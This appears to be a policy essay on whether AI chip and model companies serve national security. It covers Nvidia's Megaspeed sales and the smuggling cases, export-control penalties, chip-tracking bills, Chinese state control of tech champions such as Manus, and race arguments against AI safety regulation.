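Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Those purchases equal a little over 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the three years to January 2026, so Nvidia could have afforded to lose the customer.

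Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that Megaspeed raised no red flags when Nvidia checked it, although it had no revenue and its ownership was unclear (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with BIS's list of red flags, which includes a customer with little business background. The ownership mattered even more, because Nvidia could send chips to a Singaporean company in Malaysia without a license, but needed one if the ultimate parent was Chinese. Young cloud companies often have no revenue, and Nvidia had many as customers. It had less excuse for selling billions of dollars' worth of chips without establishing who owned the buyer.

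Jensen Huang learned in 2024 that the American government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. Some of the equipment was still in boxes, which Huang said was normal because servers often wait weeks or months for installation. But Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the visitors look inside all the boxes. Teter then stopped the shipments and put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, according to the account of the testimony in Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

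Nvidia stopped selling to a large customer on suspicion, before the government had listed that customer. This would support the link premise, but Nvidia stopped a month after the request for records, so it was also protecting itself. Nvidia's next actions are harder to defend. Senator Mike Rounds asked Huang when the company had told the Commerce Department that it had stopped selling, and Huang did not know.

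*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects Bloomberg's findings on Megaspeed. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the ban. Server makers or resellers could have supplied them without a new sale by Nvidia, but if they did, the ban did little to keep chips from Megaspeed. Nvidia also told American officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. Of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia told Washington it had visited, two said they held no Megaspeed equipment.

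Nvidia's explanations changed too. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in place and that the government had said there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. In the summer of 2026, by one account, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about one of its executives. At the Senate hearing, the reason given was the boxes. All three explanations could be partly true. But in late 2025 the government was deciding whether to blacklist Megaspeed and needed to know about the boxes, while Nvidia was telling the press that the inventory was in order.

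Nvidia's two most senior witnesses also disagree about when Huang learned of the ban. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away", while Huang had told the same House committees that he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies it regards as affiliates, in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, on the Entity List. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that four departments had wanted the listing for months and that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved in court that it sent any chips to China.

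### What Huang said about diversion

In May 2025, at a trade show in Taipei, Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it off in a backpack. That same month, Anthropic argued for tighter controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the stories as "tall tales".

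On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the earlier denials, he answered that they were not lies, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

That answer covers only one customer, although Huang's denial in Taipei was about all of them. When he made the denial, he already knew that the government was investigating Megaspeed. That February, Singapore had charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers were going, and its law minister had said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. An investigation is not proof, and a chief executive may well give a customer the benefit of the doubt, but Huang claimed more than he knew while he was asking Washington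 to loosen the controls.

Huang said at the hearing that Nvidia had complied with every export law and never knowingly diverted its chips. He blamed smuggling on "our customers’ customers’ customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers and sell them to others, so his explanation is reasonable, though limited. In his opening statement, he said more carefully that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That wording closely follows the legal standard, which depends on knowledge, but a company that had avoided finding out about diversion could truthfully say the same.

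Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times in a private interview, by House investigators' count, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, which he disputes.

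Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence that Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had committed a crime, ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reported. Faisal's *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws* (2026) reported that Blanche said the department was targeting the companies that buy Nvidia's products and send them on, and that it had charged 17 defendants in 18 months. Blanche also said the department would charge anyone at Nvidia, including Huang, if it learned of a crime.

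How far Blanche's statement clears Nvidia depends on how thoroughly the department investigated. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026) summarises a Reuters report in which three people said the department had conducted no formal investigation of Huang before President Trump spoke up for him. Huang had also given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom, and Trump had helped him get his job back. None of this makes Blanche's statement false. A prosecutor who has no evidence should say so, and the public record contains no proof that Nvidia broke the law. But the absence of evidence of a crime is a low standard for a national champion. Nvidia's own lawyers grew suspicious enough to stop the sales, yet the company gave no hint of this in its public statements over the next five months.

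### Companies that paid penalties

BIS and the Justice Department have proved or settled other cases, which show how firms behave when a listed Chinese customer wants to buy.

| Company, year of settlement | Goods | Buyer | Value of the sales | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | 7.4 million hard drives | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Cadence Design Systems, 2025 | Chip-design hardware and software | National University of Defense Technology | $45 million | Over $140 million |
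| Applied Materials, 2026 | Ion implanters, used to make chips | Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) | $126 million | $252 million |

Seagate's case is the clearest test of loyalty because its competitors faced the same choice. In August 2020 the US government extended its controls to foreign-made goods for Huawei if American technology had helped to produce them. The two other big makers of hard drives stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives and kept selling to Huawei for about a year. Because the others had complied, it became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives and gained business.

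Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knowingly sold design tools to a military university that the US government had listed in 2015 over supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons work. They used an alias for the customer, and one employee told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". The sales continued until 2021, and Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy.

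In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials shipped machines without licenses to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. It built them in Massachusetts and sent them first to its subsidiary in South Korea for assembly and testing. The company had argued that exports from Korea fell outside the restrictions on SMIC. BIS imposed the maximum penalty, twice the value of the sales.

Even the maximum penalty may deter less than it appears to. A seller with Nvidia's gross margin makes about $75 on each $100 of sales and risks a civil penalty of $200. Counting only profits and fines, the seller would gain on average from forbidden sales if the chance of a penalty were below 37.5 percent, since 37.5 percent of $200 is $75. In practice, executives also fear prison, and a company that loses its right to export could go out of business. Because fines alone may not deter violations, BIS depends on companies wanting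 to comply.

All three were American companies whose products gave the country an advantage, and they sold those products to customers the government had identified as dangerous. Hundreds of other American suppliers also had Chinese customers under restrictions and were not penalized, so these cases don't show how common violations are.

### The server smugglers

Most of the people charged with moving AI chips to China since 2025 worked for small trading companies, not for chipmakers. In Texas, Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using a supposed real-estate business to buy Nvidia chips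 for China. According to the indictment, about 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia and Thailand.

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. It also alleges that, to satisfy inspectors, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels from the real ones. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. If the allegations are true, an executive at one of Nvidia's partners was deceiving inspectors.

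The dummy servers also make Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed weaker evidence of compliance. An inspector who counts racks and reads labels could mistake dummies for real servers and report in good faith that everything is there. Opening the boxes and switching on the machines would be a better check, but Megaspeed was reluctant even to allow the boxes to be opened.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

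### What the controls cost suppliers

Companies argue that export controls hurt American suppliers more than they hurt China. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva tested whether the controls hurt suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used supply-chain records to find the American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS had put under export restrictions. They then compared those suppliers, before and after the restrictions, with similar American companies that had no restricted customer.

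The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would have predicted. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and the group about $130 billion in total, which implies roughly 150 affected suppliers. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

After the restrictions, the suppliers were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that BIS had not restricted. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries.

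The typical supplier gave up Chinese business and lost money as a result, which is a better record than the penalty cases suggest. But this may not reflect concern for the national interest. Companies have to stop selling to restricted customers, and may drop unrestricted ones because they expect Washington to restrict them next. Supply-chain records also don't show which side ended a relationship. A Chinese manufacturer that saw a neighbour lose access to American parts would have good reason to find another supplier before the same happened to it.

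The $130 billion measures investors' expectations around the announcements, not lost exports. Share prices can recover, and Nvidia's did so strongly. The study is strongest in showing that a security policy can be costly for the country's own firms, which is the point that matters for the link premise. Some of those firms' gains had come from customers whom the government regarded as a threat, so the government could not have kept the gains without accepting the threat.

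### Lobbying on chip-tracking bills

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties followed with a House version. It would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location within six months of becoming law, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Huang could not say when Nvidia told the Commerce Department, a question the reporting requirement would have settled.

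A trusted server can check a chip's location without a satellite receiver. It sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is therefore at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there takes at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone extracts the key and answers from a different machine.

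Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers would find and exploit them. His objection is strong against a device that lets someone shut a chip down remotely, which some politicians had suggested. It is much weaker against a timed question-and-answer check, which gives nobody control of the chip or access to its data.

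Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned it to explain whether the H20 contained a back door. A law requiring every advanced chip to report its location would have confirmed their suspicions while Nvidia was trying to win back Chinese buyers.

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had built its own location software, Fleet Intelligence. Huang told senators that it helps to detect and prevent smuggling. When Nvidia introduced it, installation was optional. An honest data centre may well install it to manage its machines, but a smuggler would not, so Nvidia mainly learns the location of chips that were not smuggled.

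The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, also criticized the Biden administration's three-tier export control rule in April 2025, calling it "poorly calibrated" and saying it risked undermining American leadership (SIA 2025). The objection had some force, since the rule would have required licenses for ordinary computing products around the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule the next month.

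Other companies backed tighter controls when they stood to benefit. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Amazon and Microsoft, which would have got scarce chips sooner, supported it. Nvidia opposed it, and Huang said it would do more harm than the three-tier rule. Congress left it out of the annual defence law in December 2025. Each company described its position as good for America's lead in AI.

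Several bills remain before Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would let members block sales of advanced chips to China much as they can block arms sales. The Associated Press reported after the December hearing that both this bill and the Chip Security Act had support from Republicans and Democrats. Huang told the senators that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. Nvidia could act on that by supporting a compulsory location check, though it would probably lose customers in China and some in Southeast Asia.

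## How Chinese technology firms compare

Nvidia could campaign in public against a chip-tracking bill, but a Chinese company that disliked a security measure would usually have to argue in private, because the Chinese state has more ways to punish it. China also names its champions openly. So if a firm's gains go to its country anywhere, they should in China.

### How the state picks and directs champions

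In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to each lead a field of AI: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and ten more companies followed in 2019, including Huawei, Xiaomi and the tutoring company TAL Education. Each was supposed to run a platform that smaller companies could build on. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that most alarmed Washington in 2025, was not among the fifteen. It grew out of a hedge fund, which fits Spector and colleagues' doubt that governments can pick winners.

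State money mostly goes through investment funds. The best known is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the government set up in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry. Its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

The Chinese state and the Communist Party also have influence inside companies. The party's constitution calls for a party branch in any firm with at least three party members. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, it has less formal power but gives officials a way to reach managers. The state also buys very small stakes that carry special rights. In April 2021, a company backed by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The American government's stake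 in Intel is about 10 percent but came without a board seat.

Companies also need official approval to run a payment service, publish a video game or offer a chatbot to the public. Regulators approved no new games between July 2021 and April 2022, which hurt Tencent, the largest games company. Officials can also summon executives for a talk, and they don't have to publish any order that a court could review. Much of the evidence about these informal orders therefore comes from unnamed press sources.

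### Domestic chips or Nvidia's

Huawei comes closest to what Beijing wants from a champion. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC the next year, and it has since developed the Ascend line of AI chips and a network of Chinese suppliers. But Huawei could not buy Nvidia's chips or sell freely in America, and it gains when officials steer other companies away from Nvidia. Its chip work serves the state's aim with little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of loyalty, just as a paid Pentagon contract is.

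Companies that buy chips have more to lose by following the state. In August 2025 officials urged them to avoid Nvidia's H20, particularly for government work, according to Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025). Officials also summoned Tencent and ByteDance to explain their purchases, but did not order them to stop. The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* reports that demand stayed strong because domestic suppliers such as Huawei could not make enough chips.

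Quality also mattered. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Another reason, listed by the hardware site Wccftech, was American guidance of May 2025 warning that using Huawei's chips without permission could violate US export controls. Chinese companies with large businesses abroad took the warning seriously, so some were ignoring their own government's advice partly to comply with American rules.

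Beijing then went beyond advice and barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips, Tom's Hardware reported. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* also mentions a reported ban on ByteDance using Nvidia chips in new data centres. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware, officials told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. But American regulators required the H200s they licensed to stay in China. A buyer could not satisfy both governments, which helps to explain why Nvidia shipped so few.

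Beijing seems to have preferred that companies use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, so renting them there was not plain disobedience. But it left the companies' best computing within reach of American law, as the remote-access rule showed in November 2026. Within two weeks, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to four people cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving up to half of its budget, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). Until then, the companies had kept large Nvidia budgets despite more than a year of urging from their own government.

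### Keeping AI staff at home

Beijing has been stricter about people's travel. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. By May 2026, people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to leave the country, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

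New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. They restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad or training people across borders in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, border officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving if they broke technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who committed a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return, ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports. China's internet regulator said the measures do not target ordinary travellers.

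The companies appear to have complied with the travel controls, and it is hard to see how they could have refused. The controls are evidence against the idea that a Chinese firm's talent belongs to China by default, because a government that expected its researchers to stay would not need to hold up their travel.

### Manus

The company behind Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks on its own, is the clearest case of a Chinese startup trying to leave China. In an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, a Chinese disputes lawyer traces it to Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, established in April 2022. A Singapore company followed around 2023. The team released Manus in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. That summer it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore, which Fortune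 (2026) calls a popular destination for Chinese companies trying to distance themselves from their origins.

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced it was joining Meta. *Manus第二季，浪子回头* (高 and 宋, 2026), an account by two reporters for the Chinese outlet LatePost, reports that only about ten days passed between first contact and signing. The parties never disclosed a price, and press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said Manus would shut down its operations in China.

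The commerce ministry announced on 8 January that it would check Meta's acquisition of Manus against China's rules on technology exports, outbound investment and data transfers. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). In a one-line statement on 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026).

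The Chambers analysis reconstructs how China could forbid Meta, an American company, to buy Manus, a Singaporean one. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in the country "directly or indirectly", and the country's security review rules cover deals that give a foreigner control of a business in key technologies. The NDRC prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" rather than of shares in a particular company. That wording let it treat the early research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one matter, with enough of it inside China to justify a review. The law allows no appeal against the decision.

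The NDRC gave no reasons, so its motives must be inferred. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks in *The Meta-Manus deal* that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American competitor, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade regulation. The Chambers analysis is more cautious about whether the deal broke technology export rules, because no agency has publicly found that it did. The nearest entry it finds in China's list of restricted technologies covers some AI interfaces only if they were designed for Chinese or minority languages. Both sources compare the decision to American practice, since the United States also reviews foreign acquisitions on security grounds and used that power against TikTok's Chinese owner.

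Meta said the deal complied with the law, but undid it. The founders' position in Beijing probably mattered more than the legal theory, since Meta could hardly run Manus without them. Meta also had to consider its Chinese advertisers, though nobody has shown that they influenced its decision. Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, major shareholders before the sale, bought the company back for $2 billion, and the founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Separating the two businesses meant deleting data that some users had created since the acquisition. Those users had to back up their files and restore them two days later, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

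During the dispute, Manus's daily revenue rose from $300,000 to nearly $1.5 million in three months, and none of its 150 staff left, according to 高 and 宋, who spoke to people close to the company. Beijing therefore kept a valuable company that an American rival lost. But China may lose out later if founders who hope to sell their companies to foreigners leave before they have built anything, or never start there.

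By the tests applied to American firms, Manus did not behave as a national asset. Its founders moved the research and staff abroad and agreed to sell to an American champion within days of being approached. The Chinese government recovered the company by threatening the founders' freedom to travel, which few democratic governments could do.

### Champions and regulators

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, runs the Alipay payment service. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a record. In a speech on 24 October, Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, accused Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop mentality". On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of the loans they issued jointly with banks. The Shanghai exchange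 suspended the listing on 3 November.

The regulators had a legitimate reason to act. Ant kept on its own books only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged, so it collected fees while the banks carried the risk. The timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too.

In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for punishing merchants who also sold on competing platforms. The fine equaled 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10 percent. Alibaba had by then been one of the four original AI champions for more than three years. Beijing did not break up Alibaba, which fits Sheryl Sandberg's claim that nobody would break up the Chinese companies, but it forced Ant to restructure, and Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

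TAL Education, the AI champion for schooling, did worse. In July 2021 the government banned companies from tutoring for profit in school subjects, and TAL lost most of its market value.

China has also regulated generative AI longer than most countries. Under interim rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a public service that can influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests. The developer must have at least 2,000 questions for checking what its model generates. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. Baidu showed Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, after regulators approved it. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the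 end of 2024.

The rules are mainly about political content, and officials softened them with competition in mind. A draft from April 2023 would have required training data to be true and accurate, while the final version asks developers to take effective measures to improve the data. The final version also exempts research and products that a developer does not offer to the public in China. The government's legislative plans included a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the NDRC said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This is only a stated intention, and nobody outside the government knows yet how strict the law will be.

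### Did the crackdown hurt?

Opponents of regulation can fairly point out that between 2020 and 2022 Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, investors became wary, and firms cut staff. Beijing seems to have concluded that it had gone too far. It ended the main investigations in 2023 with a fine of about 7 billion yuan on Ant. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met Ma and other founders in public, and a law to protect private business took effect that May.

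It is harder to say how much of the damage the regulators caused, because the same years brought Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American chip controls. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argued in 2022 that Beijing used the campaign to push the platforms away from consumer services and towards core technologies such as AI. If Zhang is right, some of the harm was deliberate, and some of today's Chinese AI investment is a result of the campaign. I would not put much weight on this without better evidence of where the engineers and money went.

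Even taken at face value, the episode is stronger evidence against sudden punishment than against rules. Ant learned that its listing was off two days before it was due, and a single announcement ended tutoring companies' main business. A disclosure law such as New York's RAISE Act gives companies time to prepare and lets them take complaints to court.

### Are the Chinese rivals unregulated?

Chinese developers need approval before they launch a public chatbot, which no American federal law requires. The warning that American rules would hand the lead to unregulated Chinese rivals is therefore wrong about those rivals. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This happened in 2024 and early 2025, when China's rules were already in force, so the rules evidently did not prevent it. The smaller gap doesn't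 show that the rules helped, since catching up is easier than leading.

A narrower version of the warning still holds. China's rules apply mostly when a product reaches the Chinese public, and they concern what it may say. They do little to slow the training of a model or its release to users abroad. An American law that made developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons before release would impose a burden that Chinese developers do not clearly bear today. The size of that burden depends on the test, and the difference will shrink if the November plan leads to binding safety standards.

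The warning also assumes that China is racing toward the same goal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though this judgement could soon be out of date. For now, Chinese developers such as Moonshot say that losing access to American chips would slow them down.

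## What firm conduct means for race arguments against AI safety rules

Chinese developers say that losing American chips would slow them, and American developers say that safety rules would slow them. Both could be right. The conclusion that the United States should therefore leave its AI developers alone depends on four claims:

1. The United States and China are in a race, and its result matters for security.
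2. An American developer's lead is America's lead.
3. Safety rules would slow the developer appreciably.
4. The lost speed would cost the country more security than the rules add.

How firms treat foreign customers, offshore staff, export law and their own government is evidence about claim 2, the link premise. It is little help with the rest. A simple inequality makes its role clearer. A safety rule is worth having if

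B > s × m × V

where B is the security the rule adds, m is the number of months of lead it costs, V is what a month of national lead is worth, and s is the share of a developer's lead that the country can actually use. The link premise amounts to assuming that s is 1. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and Meta's release of Llama to anyone who wanted it are reasons to think s is lower. If it were one half, a rule that cost a month would need to add only as much security as half a month's lead.

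Nobody can measure these quantities well, but the inequality shows that evidence about firms' loyalty can't settle on its own whether a safety rule is justified. A rule that adds no security is a bad rule however selfish the firms are, and if V is enormous, even a small s leaves a strong case for speed.

A self-interested speaker can be right about the other premises of a race argument, and sometimes about the link premise too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. That is a good reason to distrust Altman's claim, but it doesn't settle what China is doing in 2026. Judge Greene took a sensible approach to the AT&T study, admitting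 it but giving it less weight. Claims from an interested witness should be checked against evidence from other sources.

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, accepts that the US and China compete, but disputes the story that China is sprinting towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

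Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence comes mostly from what Chinese officials write and fund. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that current methods will be enough for AGI, and that the leadership has not made it a national target. Beijing has focused on getting ordinary businesses to use AI. Transformer, drawing on a later paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that the government's main AI plan never mentions AGI, and that in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led attempt would need.

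This is good evidence about declared priorities and weaker evidence about anything secret. It also doesn't rule out a race run by companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and companies can pursue it without a government order, as OpenAI did. Since the 2025 article, Beijing has made leading researchers ask permission to travel and forced Meta to give up Manus, which suggests that it doesn't see AI as just another useful technology.

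Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also see a race between companies, in which American firms compete with each other to build AGI and use the prospect of Chinese AGI as justification. American safety rules would apply to that race whatever China intends.

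Some of the American government's choices are hard to reconcile with a race. Rendall and colleagues point to its decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The American government might instead believe in a milder race for customers and standards, which would make V much smaller.

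### The best case for staying ahead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the strongest version of the race argument, which it calls the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI. Progress then compounds, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons and defences that a rival cannot match, perhaps including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, and can then disarm the rival with little harm to itself.

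Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive once AI takes over AI research. If he is right, the fact that past leads have lasted only months does not refute his argument. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh allows that such a shift is plausible at some point.

Aschenbrenner's argument is also more careful about safety than the lobbying that resembles it. He wanted the United States to have a healthy lead partly so that it could "cash in" some of it by slowing down at the most dangerous moment to make sure the systems were under control. This is the best reason to want a lead, because it is based on a serious concern about losing control, and it is also a reason to have some means of slowing down.

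Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan because China might attack before it fell hopelessly behind, Washington might not spend its lead on safety, and a government that monopolised superintelligence could become a dictatorship at home. The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says Chinese developers would probably follow an American breakthrough closely, so America might lose its monopoly as it lost the one on the atomic bomb. The dominance doctrine also assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. This is one of the most important assumptions in the debate, and safety testing exists to check it.

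Several closely matched companies hold America's lead over China. If Anthropic paused for a month to investigate an alarming test result, it would lose customers to OpenAI and Google long before China caught up. No company can therefore use the country's lead for safety work on its own without losing ground to its rivals. A rule that bound all of them could make this possible, and so could an agreement like the one Altman and Brockman proposed in November. On this reasoning, a common rule is part of what makes a lead valuable.

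### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri takes the race for granted and asks whether abandoning oversight would help to win it. The "Regulation Sacrifice", in Abiri's definition, is the view that a month of extra speed is always worth more to national security than any risk that near-term oversight could remove, so states should get ahead first and regulate afterwards. The view makes three assumptions:

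- **Durable lead.** A burst of unregulated speed produces a gap that rivals can't quickly close.
- **Low drag.** Rules cost enough time or money to matter. (The name is confusing, since the assumption is that the drag from rules is high.)
- **Net security benefit.** Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

The three assumptions Abiri lists do not include the link premise, that a company's lead is available to its country. Someone could accept all three and still doubt that premise.

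Abiri gives plenty of evidence against a durable American lead in AI. The United States has around ten times China's AI computing capacity, and in 2024 its AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment, compared with $9.3 billion for China's. Even so, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. Knowledge spread through openly released models, researchers changing jobs, falling computing costs and theft, including a breach at OpenAI in 2023.

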